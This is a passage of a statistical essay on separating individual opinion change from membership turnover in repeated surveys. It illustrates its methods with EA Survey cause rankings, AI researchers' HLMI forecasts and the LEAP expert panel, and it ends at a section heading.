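These results are consistent. Thirty-five people stopped putting poverty first, but only 17 people in all dropped it from the top two ratings, so at least 18 of the 35 still rated it near-top. Many people also raised AI into the top two ratings without putting it first. Most of those who changed their ratings seem to have begun prioritizing AI alongside poverty, which fits the overlap between the two causes' supporters in later waves.

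Choosing the cutoff after seeing the answers can make either shift look decisive or doubtful, so a report should give the results at both cutoffs. The AI shift at the lower cutoff is convincing even after dozens of tests, because a result that strong would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times if there were no real shift.

Net figures aren't enough to judge whether a shift is due to chance, because the test divides by the total number of people who moved. The same net shift is weaker evidence when more people moved in both directions. Hurford and Barnett give politics a net loss of 13 people. If only those 13 had moved, chi-squared would be 13, but if 59 people had moved, 23 towards politics and 36 away, it would be about 2.9, which could easily be chance.

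The share of the group that supported AI as a top or near-top cause rose by 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Two separate samples of 184 people would have had a margin of about 10 points, because chance differences between the samples would have added noise.

For AI, the matched and unlinked results point in the same direction. Among all respondents, the share who wanted no resources for AI fell from 16% to 6%, which could have happened entirely because sceptics left. The matched answers show that people who stayed also became more supportive, although this shift was at the other end of the scale.

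Poverty was still the community's most popular cause in 2017, when 41% of all respondents called it the top priority. That figure doesn't show that, among the matched people, three had stopped calling poverty the top priority for every one who had started. Newcomers in 2017 favoured work on poverty more than veterans did, and they may have replaced some of the support it had lost.

The 184 people are a small part of the community, and anyone who had left EA because they thought worries about AI were overblown was unlikely to be among them. Linking answers also doesn't correct for changes to the survey form, since a reworded option affects everyone's second answer. The survey's rating options didn't reach their present wording until 2018, though small differences in wording seem unlikely to produce a 36-to-7 split.

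Hurford and Barnett take the shift as a sign that more exposure to EA makes people more inclined to support AI safety. That is one possible explanation, but all 184 people had also lived through two more years of AI news, and matching their answers can't separate the effect of the community from that of the news.

### AI researchers, 2016 to 2019

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and 49 had given usable HLMI forecasts in the same question format both times. The team also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and got 289 usable forecasts. This gave them both matched and unmatched data for nearly the same period.

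| | 50% date, 2016 | 50% date, 2019 | Wait until that date | Chance of HLMI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 2058 | 2060 | 42 years → 41 years | 53% → 50% |
| The 49 matched people | 2062 | 2076 | 46 years → 57 years | 47% → 31% |

(The 2016 date is usually given as 2061. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of the fitted curves' parameters, where the original analysis averaged the probabilities.)

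The separate samples suggest that the field's forecasts barely changed, with the expected wait for HLMI shortening by one year over three years. Among the matched people, the wait grew by eleven years. If the 49 were typical of researchers who stayed in the field, then those researchers had come to expect HLMI much later, and the people who arrived after 2016 must have expected it much sooner to keep the overall date near 2060. The steady ESPAI date between 2016 and 2022 could then hide opposite changes that cancelled out.

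The evidence for this shift is weak. When Zhang and colleagues randomly reassigned the forecasts to the two years, a gap as large appeared about one time in ten, so they don't count the shift as statistically significant.

The shift also depends on the question's format. The survey asked 22 of the 49 for the probability of HLMI within each of three time horizons. Their average probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%, and a paired test gave a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. The other 27 received three probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to be that likely. Their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059, with a p-value of 0.86. If researchers had really come to expect HLMI later, both formats should have shown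 it. With two tests, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck is about 10%.

The two groups also forecast different targets in 2019. The matched people saw the original definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The fresh sample saw an easier target, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have an earlier date, so the fresh sample might well have given a date later than 2060 for the original one. If so, the field as a whole might also have appeared to be growing more cautious, which would remove much of the contrast between the matched people and everyone else.

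The survey's forecasts of narrower milestones also differed between the separate samples and the matched people, and the comparison has a similar flaw. In the separate samples, researchers in 2019 expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than researchers in 2016 had, including a machine-written bestseller 25 years sooner. But the matched people who gave a number of years predicted longer waits the second time (p = 0.04). The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. That happens later, so a person whose views hadn't changed should have given a longer wait in 2019. The new wording could therefore explain the matched people's longer waits by itself. It also makes the separate samples' shift towards earlier dates more believable, because it should have pushed those answers later.

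Sixty-eight people answered the question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity in both 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues scored each outcome from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), then weighted the scores by the probabilities each person gave. The matched people's average was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. Among all respondents, most of whom answered only once, the average rose from 0.52 to about 0.61, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% to 2%.

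Individuals may have grown more hopeful too, so these results don't establish that the field grew more hopeful through turnover alone. The margin of error on the matched people's change is about 0.18, so their views could have risen by 0.09. The rise among all respondents wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.08).

### Were the people who came back typical?

Matching removes one source of error but introduces another, because the people who return may differ from those who don't. An analyst can easily check part of this by comparing the returners' first answers with those of everyone in the first wave.

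Suppose 400 forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, and 100 of them come back a year later. The analyst looks up what those 100 said the first time and finds an average of 26%. With A as the full first-wave average, R as the returners' first-wave average and *r* as the share who returned, the people who didn't return must have started at:

(A − *r* × R) / (1 − *r*) = (20 − 0.25 × 26) / 0.75 = 18%

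The returners were more worried than the others from the start. If they still average 26% at the second wave, their average has not changed. An analyst who skipped the check and compared 20% from the first wave with 26% from the second would report a six-point rise in concern that never happened.

For the AI researchers the check gives a mild warning. The 49 returners' forecasts in 2016 combined to 2062, four years later than the 2058 for the full wave. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but there is also a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues found that 14% of those who replied in 2019 had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, so a group with fewer of them would start with a later date. (When the team considered all the traits together, none of them predicted replying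 to a statistically significant degree.)

Each person is compared with their own earlier answer, so a later starting point doesn't by itself distort the measured change. The measure would be distorted if the missing people's answers would have changed differently. For example, if researchers educated in Asia kept their early dates between 2016 and 2019 while others pushed theirs back, the 14-year shift is too large. The team could give the Asian-educated returners extra weight to make up for the missing ones, but 14% of 84 replies is about a dozen people, and there are fewer among the 49, so the correction would depend on a handful of individuals.

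Matched data can pass this check and still be misleading. Suppose that in the invented example all 400 forecasters start at 20%. Over the year, 100 of them become more worried, raise their estimates to 40% and answer the second survey. The other 300 lose interest, lower their estimates to 10% and don't reply. The returners' first answers match the full first wave exactly, and the matched data show the average estimate doubling, but the average across all 400 people has fallen to 17.5%. The first wave can't reveal this kind of selection because the two groups began to differ only afterwards.

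The EA Survey's organisers have the data to compare the 184 people's 2015 ratings with those of all 2015 respondents. If the 184 already favoured AI more than the others did, that would suggest they were becoming more involved in the AI part of the movement.

### Experts and superforecasters, 2025 to 2026

The first two studies matched people after the fact. The Forecasting Research Institute instead signed people up in advance to answer questions every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with a separate group from the general public. The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from an earlier wave.

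The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists assign probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040, which gives each person's forecast an average level.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The average for members of the public who completed both waves hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of matched experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. The rise in the experts' average suggests that most of those who switched to level 8 had previously chosen a lower level, though some could have switched from level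 9 or 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. It is unclear from the wording whether these percentages cover only the 264 or also include the public. If they cover only the 264, about 40 people rose by more than one level and 29 fell by more than one. The paired test on those counts gives (40 − 29)² / 69, or about 1.8, well below the threshold of 3.84. With the same percentages, the result would pass the threshold only in a group of more than about 620 people.

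The large moves nearly cancel out, so they don't establish a shift on their own. If they averaged a level and a half in each direction, they would have added only 0.06 to the overall average, and most of the rise must have come from the many people who raised their forecasts by less than a level. Experts now expect more from AI on average, but about one participant in nine came to expect much less. Comparing the two averages without matching participants would have hidden this.

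Neither ESPAI nor the EA Survey uses this scale, so there is no trend from unmatched samples to compare with this result. The Institute has published the first wave's forecasts, though, so it is possible to check whether the experts who returned differed from those who dropped out. The matched experts averaged 7.86 in the first wave. If the average for all first-wave experts was about the same, those who dropped out began with similar views. If it was lower, say 7.6, the panel has been losing the people who expected least from AI, and its average will drift upward in future waves even if nobody changes their mind.

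Later waves asked new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, whose topic is closer to what people usually mean by concern about AI. That wave asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which asked about possible benefits in June and July 2026. Both write-ups give forecasts from a single date and don't compare the same people's answers over time.

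The ninth wave could become a valuable baseline because it measures separately how likely people think rapid progress is and how dangerous they think it would be. A rise in someone's overall risk estimate could come from an increase in either. If the Institute asks the same people the same questions again, it can tell which belief has changed.

### What matching adds

In the invented community where support for AI rose from 40% to 50% while 30% of members were replaced, the totals were consistent with a change in stayers' support of anywhere from −29 to +57 points. If a matched sample of stayers showed a rise of 6 points, with a margin of error of 7, the estimate would be much narrower. Stayers make up 70% of the community, so they would account for 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points of the overall 10-point rise, and turnover for the other 5.8.

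Within the margin of error, turnover could account for anywhere from 0.9 to 10.7 points. This range is still wide, but it comes from ordinary sampling error, which more respondents can reduce. With four times as many matched people, the range would narrow to between about 3 and 8 points.

The calculation requires a turnover rate, and the matched people must resemble those who stayed but weren't matched. None of the three studies supplies both. Two of them do show that a group of committed effective altruists came to view AI more favorably as a cause in 2015–17, and that a panel of experts and forecasters slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact in 2025–26. The researchers' result from 2016–19 is best treated as a reason to run a larger panel, which Zhang and colleagues also recommend.

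These findings are weak evidence about the people who work on AI safety today. The two older studies ended before ChatGPT existed, and roughly 60% of the alignment researchers polled in 2024 had entered the field since early 2022, so most of them could not have been in either study as alignment researchers. One study followed 184 effective altruists of every kind, and the other followed 49 machine-learning researchers, few of whom had probably worked on safety.

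LEAP is current, but its organisers built it for another purpose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that they sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. These experts' forecasts differ from those of the safety field's leaders. The panel's median forecast for when most of its members would agree that AGI exists was 2050, assuming this happens this century. Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The definitions differ, but differences between the two groups probably explain much of the 17-year gap.

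The repeated LEAP question also measures the size of AI's impact but not whether it is good or bad. A panellist who raises their rating of AI from level 8 to level 9 may have become more worried, more hopeful, or both.

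## How much does asking people when they joined recover?

Linking each person's answers across waves directly shows whether they changed their mind, but few surveys do it. Asking people when they joined is much easier, and the EA Survey recorded this in its 2015, 2017 and 2018 waves.

Everyone who joined in the same year forms an *entry cohort*. The year someone joined never changes, so nobody can enter the 2016 cohort in 2019, and between two later waves the cohort can only lose members. At the first wave, its average blends people who will stay with people who will leave. At the second, only the stayers remain. As before, S1 and S2 are the stayers' averages at the two waves, L is the leavers' average and *l* is the share who leave. Then:

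**change in the cohort's average = (S2 − S1) + *l*(S1 − L)**

The joiners' term has gone, which leaves the change among stayers and the leavers' term.

An analyst can also treat everyone who had joined by the first wave as one large cohort. In the three invented communities of 1,000 people, support for AI always rose from 40% to 50%, but for different reasons. With a question about entry year, the same surveys would show this:

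| | Community A | Community B | Community C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among people who had joined by wave 1 | 40% → 50% | 40% → 43.75% | 40% → 38.6% |
| Change the analyst sees | +10 points | +3.75 points | −1.4 points |
| Part due to stayers changing their minds (hidden) | +10 points | 0 | −4.3 points |
| Part due to who left (hidden) | 0 | +3.75 points | +2.9 points |

The three communities no longer look alike. In C, the analyst can see that support did not rise among earlier members and that newcomers account for the whole increase. B is easier to misread, because support among its earlier members rose by almost four points although none of them changed their mind.

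Two unlinked snapshots gave two equations with six unknowns. If everyone answers, entry year supplies four of the six: the joiners' share, the joiners' average, the stayers' average at the second wave and, by counting, the share who left. The one remaining equation contains both the stayers' average at the first wave (S1) and the leavers' average (L), so it can't determine either. In C, where 30% of members left, the totals alone meant the stayers' average could have changed by anything from −29 to +57 points. Entry year narrows that to between −19 and +24 points, a range half as wide that still includes both rises and falls.

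This comparison requires asking about entry year only in the second survey, because everyone who answered the first had already joined. A community that has never asked could add the question to its next survey and find out how much people who joined since the last one changed the average.

### Firebaugh's decomposition

With several waves, an analyst can use each entry year separately. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a method called *linear decomposition* for studying how younger generations replace older ones. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, sets it out with year of birth, but year of entry works the same way. The analyst fits one regression to all the answers from all the waves:

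answer = constant + *p* × survey year + *e* × entry year

The slope *p* is the yearly change in the answers of people who joined at the same time. The slope *e* is the difference, within any one wave, between people who joined a year apart. Multiplying each slope by the change in its average gives the two parts of the trend:

**within-cohort change = *p* × years between the waves**

**cohort replacement = *e* × change in the average entry year**

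Anything left over is a residual. Here is an invented community with waves in 2018 and 2022, in which people join only every fourth year:

| Joined | Members in 2018 | Support for AI in 2018 | Members in 2022 | Support for AI in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 500 | 36% | 250 | 40% |
| 2018 | 500 | 44% | 250 | 48% |
| 2022 | – | – | 500 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 50% |

Each cohort's support rises by 4 points in four years, so *p* is 1 point a year. Within each wave, support is 8 points higher among people who joined four years later, so *e* is 2 points per entry year. The average entry year moves from 2016 to 2019. Within-cohort change therefore accounts for 1 × 4 = 4 points of the 10-point rise, and cohort replacement accounts for the other 2 × 3 = 6 points.

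The method fits real data less neatly. *Contextualizing Trends in Television Viewing and Computer Use Among U.S. Children* (Kranjac and Kranjac, 2026) applied it to children aged 5 to 11, whose average daily screen time rose by 1.31 hours between 2001 and 2018. Within-cohort change contributed +3.09 hours. The average year of birth rose by 14 years, and cohort replacement contributed −1.97 hours. Together the two components add up to 1.12 hours, leaving a residual of 0.19 hours.

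The method assumes that support changes linearly, and at the same pace in old and new cohorts. It also assumes that respondents report the same entry year each time, although someone who drifted into EA over several years may give a different year when asked again. Each wave must reach a similar mix of people from each cohort. Interpreting within-cohort change as people changing their minds also requires assuming that those who left held the same views as those who stayed.

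The last assumption can easily fail. In the invented community, the 2014 cohort had 180 AI supporters and 320 others in 2018. If 56% of the supporters and 47% of the others stayed, the cohort's 4-point rise would appear without anyone changing their mind.

The screen-time study also shows how much within-cohort change can differ from change in individual people. A five-year-old in 2001 was an adult by 2017, so no child could have been in both the first and last waves. The method still attributes 3.09 hours to change within cohorts, because it extends changes measured over shorter spans to the full 17 years. For instance, children born between 1999 and 2001 averaged 2.44 hours at ages 5 to 6 and 3.16 at ages 9 to 11. Kranjac and Kranjac say that these are synthetic cohorts, not the same children. Likewise, in a community with fast turnover, a ten-year trend could have a large within-cohort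 part even if few of the original members remain.

*Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change in Nonresponse Bias* (Gummer, 2019) uses an algebraic version that doesn't assume change follows a straight line. It multiplies the change in each cohort's answers by that cohort's average share of the population, and the change in each cohort's share by its average answer. When Kranjac and Kranjac tried an algebraic version, their results changed little. The formula is awkward to apply to a community because people who joined after the first wave have no first-wave answer to put into it.

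### When the sceptics leave

Suppose an entry cohort has 400 members, of whom 120 (30%) support AI. Over the next few years half the cohort leaves, including 20 supporters. The remaining 200 people include 100 supporters, so support in the cohort has risen from 30% to 50% although nobody changed their mind. The equation also gives a 20-point rise, since support was 50% among stayers and 10% among leavers, making the leaving term 0.5 × (50 − 10) = 20 points.

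An analyst who knows that half the cohort stayed, but not which half, can put limits on the stayers' original support. If all 120 supporters were among the 200 stayers, the stayers' original support was 60%. If all 120 left, it was 0%. Since the stayers ended at 50%, their true change is between −10 and +50 points. Naively comparing the cohort's averages would give +20 points.

This problem is much milder for the birth cohorts sociologists usually study, because people leave them only by dying or emigrating. Fosse expects repeated surveys and panels to show similar changes in birth cohorts as they age, with some differences as the cohorts' composition changes. People can leave a social movement whenever they lose interest, and those who lose interest may well disagree with its priorities.

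There is some evidence that people leaving EA would raise the ratings of longtermist causes, which include AI risk, among those who stay. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* report, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 26% of less engaged respondents, who presumably leave more often. If a cohort were split equally between the two groups, and 80% of the highly engaged stayed but only 40% of the less engaged, the share who put longtermist causes first would rise from 36.5% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. This modest rise reflects only differences in engagement, and it would be larger if AI sceptics also left more often than equally engaged supporters.

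Who responds can also change within a cohort. Gummer compared the mix of birth cohorts in the German and American general social surveys with official population figures from 1980 to 2012. The mismatch changed mostly because the same cohorts became more or less willing to respond, or easier or harder to reach, and much less because new cohorts arrived. The direction of change often reversed from one survey to the next. In Germany, the mismatch shrank when the organisers began sampling from population registers and grew when they returned to the old method for one wave. The EA Survey changes its recruitment channels between waves, so it may reach different members of the 2016 cohort each time, and knowing their entry year doesn't correct for that.

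### Tenure, events and the kind of people who join

Once people have said what year they joined, asking how long they have belonged would only check their memory and arithmetic, because tenure equals survey year minus entry year. For example, someone who joined in 2014 and answers in 2022 has a tenure of eight years.

This also creates a problem of interpretation that no sample size can solve. Analysts would like to separate three influences on people's views:

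- a *tenure effect*, if spending time in the community changes people
- a *period effect*, if events in a given year change everyone
- a *cohort effect*, if people who joined at different times differ in lasting ways

*Cross-Group Differences in APC Effects*, by Gowen, Fosse and Winship, explains that following one cohort can't separate age from period because both advance together. Comparing two cohorts at the same age can't separate cohort from period, because they reach that age in different years.

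In the invented community with waves in 2018 and 2022, all three of these accounts predict every percentage in the table exactly:

| Account | Effect of each year of tenure | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of joining a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events persuade everyone, and later joiners are keener | 0 | +1 point | +2 points |
| Membership persuades people, and later joiners are much keener | +1 point | 0 | +3 points |
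| Events persuade everyone, but membership wears enthusiasm down | −2 points | +3 points | 0 |

Adding any number to the tenure and cohort effects and subtracting it from the period effect leaves the predictions unchanged. But the second account implies that the community is persuading its members about AI, while the third implies that it is slowly dissuading them.

Norval Glenn, another sociologist, objected to Firebaugh's decomposition for this reason, arguing that it is meaningful only when age itself has no effect. For a community, the equivalent condition is that tenure has no effect. In the third account, the year someone joins makes no lasting difference, and newcomers are keener only because members lose enthusiasm over time. The method still assigns 6 points to cohort replacement. Newcomers did raise the average by that much, but it would be wrong to conclude that the community had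 started to attract a new type of person. Firebaugh himself described the method as "meant to be descriptive, not causal".

In the screen-time results, for example, replacement came out negative, probably because the later-born children in any one survey are also younger, and younger children have less screen time. Among 7- and 8-year-olds, those born in 2005–07 averaged 3.25 hours, compared with 2.74 for those born in 1996–98, so the negative sign doesn't seem to mean that later-born children spend less time on screens at the same age.

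Fosse's reply to the identification problem is to report what the data do determine. The three separate effects are out of reach, but certain sums and differences of them are the same in every account that fits:

| Comparison | What it combines | Value in the invented community |
|---|---|---|
| One entry cohort across waves | Tenure effect + period effect | +1 point a year |
| People with the same tenure across waves | Cohort effect + period effect | +3 points a year |
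| Entry cohorts within one wave | Cohort effect − tenure effect | +2 points per entry year |

The second row compares, for example, new members in 2018, at 44%, with new members in 2022, at 56%. A community can therefore establish that its members become keener as the years pass, and that each intake starts out keener than the last, without knowing why. Fosse recommends the first two comparisons and warns that people easily mistake the third for change over time. The slope *e* in Firebaugh's regression is a comparison of the third kind.

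The approach goes back to Norman Ryder, a demographer who argued in 1965 that a population can change through the succession of cohorts even if no individual changes. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, quote him calling the separate contributions of age, period and cohort "a question without an answer". They are less strict, and suggest starting with pure description and adding assumptions one at a time. In the invented community, an analyst who assumes that membership never makes people less keen on AI can rule out the third account. Under that assumption, events added at most 1 point a year, and joining a year later goes with at least 2 points more support.

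Sudden changes are also easier to interpret than steady ones. Suppose support in every entry cohort is flat across three waves and then jumps by 8 points. A steady effect of tenure can't produce a jump, so something must have happened around that time. Fosse agrees that the data identify such departures from a straight line, but not the overall trend. The event could still have caused the jump by driving people out. After FTX collapsed, for instance, people may have left every cohort at once.

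### Following averages in place of people

Economists extend the cohort idea with the *pseudo-panel*, a method that Kim (2026), in *Pseudo-Panel Event Studies*, traces to a 1985 proposal by Angus Deaton. The analyst groups the respondents in each wave by some fixed trait, averages each group's answers, and follows those averages over time as if each group were one person. *Can Education Motivate Individual Health Demands* (2021) builds a pseudo-panel from five years of Chinese surveys. Respondents reported whether they had a local health record, and the pseudo-panel uses the share of each cohort that said yes.

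According to *Introducing Super Pseudo Panels* (2019), analysts typically group people by stable traits, such as gender or year of birth. Entry year is also stable, but engagement with EA isn't, because people move between levels.

The analyst also has to choose between many small cohorts and a few large ones. If the 1,850 people who rated causes in 2024 were split into ten equal cohorts, each would have 185 members. With 185 members in each of two waves, the change in a cohort's support would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Five cohorts of 370 would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but each would combine people who joined under different circumstances.

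*Panel and Pseudo-Panel Estimation of Cross-Sectional and Time Series Elasticities* (2007) describes two further problems. The first is that a sampled average is an error-prone measure of the cohort's true average. Deaton proposed a correction for this error, and larger samples also reduce it. The second is that the people who make up a cohort change over time, so the cohort's underlying character can drift in a way that one person's would not, and a larger sample doesn't fix this.

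Kim was able to check a pseudo-panel against a real panel, which is rarely possible. Kim estimated the "child penalty", which is how much more parenthood reduces women's employment or earnings than men's. Repeated cross-sections don't show what new parents were doing before the birth, so the pseudo-panel uses childless people of the same age and background from earlier waves instead. In Korean panel data, this gave an employment penalty of 42.1%, against 46.9% when Kim followed the same people over time. The earnings penalties were 64.7% and 65.6%. That is encouraging, although another of Kim's estimators put the employment penalty at 35–38% and the earnings penalty at 42–47%.

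The method works if childless people resemble the parents they stand in for. Kim points out that the childless group mixes future parents with people who will never have children, and that any unmeasured difference between them biases the result. An entry cohort has the same weakness, because its first-wave average mixes people who will stay with people who will leave, and the survey can't show which are which. Good agreement in Korean employment data is therefore only weak evidence that the method works for a movement whose members may leave because of the opinions the survey measures.

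### Veterans and newcomers in 2017

In their analysis of the 2017 EA Survey, Hurford and Barnett compared veterans, who had learned about EA by 2013, with newcomers, who had learned about it later. About half of veterans rated AI as a top or near-top priority, and a smaller share of newcomers did. Veterans were far less likely than newcomers to rate global poverty that highly, though most veterans still did. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), and both remained when Hurford and Barnett moved the dividing year anywhere from 2011 to 2015.

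This comparison of cohorts within one wave mixes the effect of tenure with lasting differences between early and late joiners, so it doesn't show that people arrive caring about poverty and become more concerned about AI over time. Perhaps the people who found EA before 2014, when it was smaller and less well known, were always more interested in AI.

Fosse's data on trust show how badly such a comparison can mislead. In American surveys from 1972 to 2018, older people were on the whole more trusting than younger people interviewed in the same year because they belonged to more trusting generations. Birth cohorts followed through time became slightly less trusting overall, whereas the comparison between ages suggests that people grow more trusting as they get older.

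Hurford and Barnett recognised the problem and looked back at the 2015 wave, in which newcomers were *less* favourable to poverty as a cause than veterans, the reverse of 2017. If time in the community alone made people less favourable to it at a steady rate, newcomers should have been more favourable in both years. Something else must have changed, either who joined, how the two groups' views moved, or who answered the survey.

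Part of the explanation may be that "newcomers" were not a fixed group. If Hurford and Barnett used the same dividing line for both waves, the 2015 newcomers had joined in 2014 or 2015, while the 2017 newcomers also included everyone who had joined since. Nobody new could enter the veteran group. Comparing the two waves using only people who joined in 2014 or 2015 would exclude the later arrivals. If that group's support for poverty as a cause hardly changed, the people who joined in 2016 and 2017 probably caused the reversal.

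The survey form may also have affected the veterans' results. McGeoch and Hurford, who helped run the 2017 survey, created a shorter "Donations Only" version for people who had taken part before. If it left out the question about causes, as its name suggests, these comparisons omit the veterans who chose it, who may have been less involved than the others.

The conclusion about AI is better supported than the one about poverty, because the 184 matched respondents also moved towards AI. Matched answers can reveal changes that a comparison of veterans and newcomers would miss. The matched respondents moved towards animal welfare on balance, even though veterans and newcomers didn't differ significantly in their support for it. This could happen if events or arguments had moved everyone at about the same rate, since that would leave no gap between the groups.

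### How many people stay?

The limits we can put on how much stayers changed depend heavily on how many people leave, and nobody knows precisely how many leave EA. Wildeford compares three estimates in *EA Survey 2018*.

The first uses cohort sizes. Anyone who answered the 2014 survey, for example, must have joined by 2014. Wildeford therefore compared the number of people who took an early survey with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by the year of that survey. The result suggests that about 60% remain after four to five years.

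The second estimate uses encrypted email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in 2015 and identified as effective altruists, 16% appeared under the same address in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Of those who gave one in 2017, 27% appeared again in 2018. In the conclusion, Wildeford treats the 16% and the 60% as though both covered four to five years, but the email matches span only one to three years.

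The third estimate comes from Giving What We Can, which reported in 2014 that 5.8% of its members stopped donating each year. At that rate, about 74% (0.942⁵) would still be donating after five years. Wildeford thinks this is probably too high because it extrapolates from a single year. The estimate is also based on people who had pledged part of their income, who may not be typical of EA.

The email figure is so much lower because a person counts as retained only if they are still involved, answer the survey again, and give the same email address. If 60% stay for four to five years, roughly 80% should stay for two. If 40% of those answered again, and half of them gave the same address, the match rate would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16%. Wildeford found the same rate, so the two estimates don't really conflict.

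The email match rate fell only from 16% after two years to 15% after three. If departures were the main reason for the low figure, the rate should have kept falling. Most of the loss seems to happen once, when people don't answer again or give a different address, though the rate may instead have held steady because the 2018 survey was better at reaching earlier respondents.

The cohort-size estimate has a different weakness. It compares two samples of the community, so it is right only if both surveys reached the same share of members:

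measured retention = true retention × (share reached later / share reached earlier)

If true retention was 45%, and the early survey reached 30% of members while the later one reached 40%, measured retention would be 45% × 40/30 = 60%. Wildeford warns that early members who first answered a later survey make retention look too high. Early members who are tired of filling in surveys make it look too low, and the two errors may not cancel.

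The choice between these figures matters for reading a trend. Take a cohort whose support for AI rises from 30% to 50%, and suppose the analyst knows what share of it stayed:

| Share of the cohort that stayed | Possible change among stayers |
|---|---|
| 100% | +20 points |
| 90% | +17 to +28 points |
| 74% | +9 to +45 points |
| 60% | 0 to +50 points |
| 50% | −10 to +50 points |
| 16% | −50 to +50 points |

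If retention were 74%, as at Giving What We Can, the rise would prove that some stayers had come to support AI. At 60%, it would fall just short of proving this, because all the original supporters could have stayed while more than half of the others left. An analyst who mistook the 16% match rate for retention would conclude that the cohort's averages show nothing about the people who stayed.

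## Which further questions would narrow the uncertainty?

If everyone answers, asking members which year they joined leaves two unknowns, the stayers' average at the first wave (S1) and the leavers' average (L). One equation links them, so learning either gives the other. In community C, 40% of members supported AI at the first wave, and 30% of members then left. If an analyst learned that 33% of the leavers had supported AI, the stayers' original support would be (40 − 0.3 × 33) / 0.7 = 43%. Their support was 39% at the second wave, so it had fallen by about 4 points.

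Real surveys also miss people and change their forms, so some of these additions deal with those problems instead.

| Addition | What it pins down | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| View on joining, or at the last wave | Stayers' earlier views | People remember what they thought | People who changed their minds and then left |
| Whether they answered earlier waves | How much of the community an earlier wave reached | People remember taking the survey | People who never answer |
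| Recent change in engagement | Whether people drifting away hold different views | They resemble people who leave | People who have already gone |
| Intention to leave | The same, a few years ahead | Intentions predict departures | Departures nobody foresaw |
| Code for linking waves | Each returning person's change | Returners resemble other stayers | Whether a missing person left or just didn't reply |
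| Short survey of leavers | Leavers' views, then and now | Leavers who reply resemble those who don't | How stayers who never reply changed |
| One question with fixed wording | Whether a new form caused the change | The words keep their meaning | Everything about who belongs and who answers |

### Asking people to look back

The easiest way to learn what people still in the community used to think is to ask them. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* included a question on whether people had most prioritised a different cause when they first got involved and, if so, which one. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% had changed cause. Among the 784 who described their earlier cause, 57% named global poverty and 11% named climate change, the next most common answer.

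The question about changing causes didn't ask what people had moved to, so the analysts inferred it from another question, which made everyone choose one of five broad causes. About 54% of those who had changed chose the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk but also engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them may have favoured the long-term future all along, since a person who moved from biosecurity to AI risk would count as having changed cause.

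This is evidence of within-person change because each respondent reported both an old view and a new one. Someone who arrived already convinced about AI and stayed convinced would have ticked "same cause", so an influx of such people would not have added to the number reporting a change. About 23% of respondents (54% of the 42%) had changed cause and now chose the long-term future, and they made up more than half of its supporters. By contrast, Rethink Priorities found that 84% of those who chose global poverty had never changed cause.

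The answers cover the time since each person joined, which averaged 3.6 years for those who had changed, so they can't explain the trend between two particular waves. Asking people how they would have answered in 2024, rather than when they joined, would fit the equation better.

Surveys of current members miss people who changed their minds and then left, and including them could reverse the result. Suppose 200 people join a community because of poverty and 200 because of AI. Sixty of the first group come to prefer AI and stay. Eighty of the second group lose faith in work on AI, and sixty of those leave. A survey of the remaining members would find 60 people who had moved towards AI and 20 who had moved away, a net gain of 40, but counting the people who left would show a net loss of 20.

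Memory is also unreliable, sometimes enough to reverse a trend. In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) compared the satisfaction with EA that people reported in late 2022 with what the same people recalled a year later. The average they reported was 7.4 out of 10, but the average they recalled was 6.9. Comparing the two surveys showed a fall in satisfaction, while comparing current satisfaction with recalled satisfaction showed a rise. Respondents may have been remembering a low point some weeks after the first survey, so a retrospective question should name a date or event that people can remember.

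### Linking answers without names

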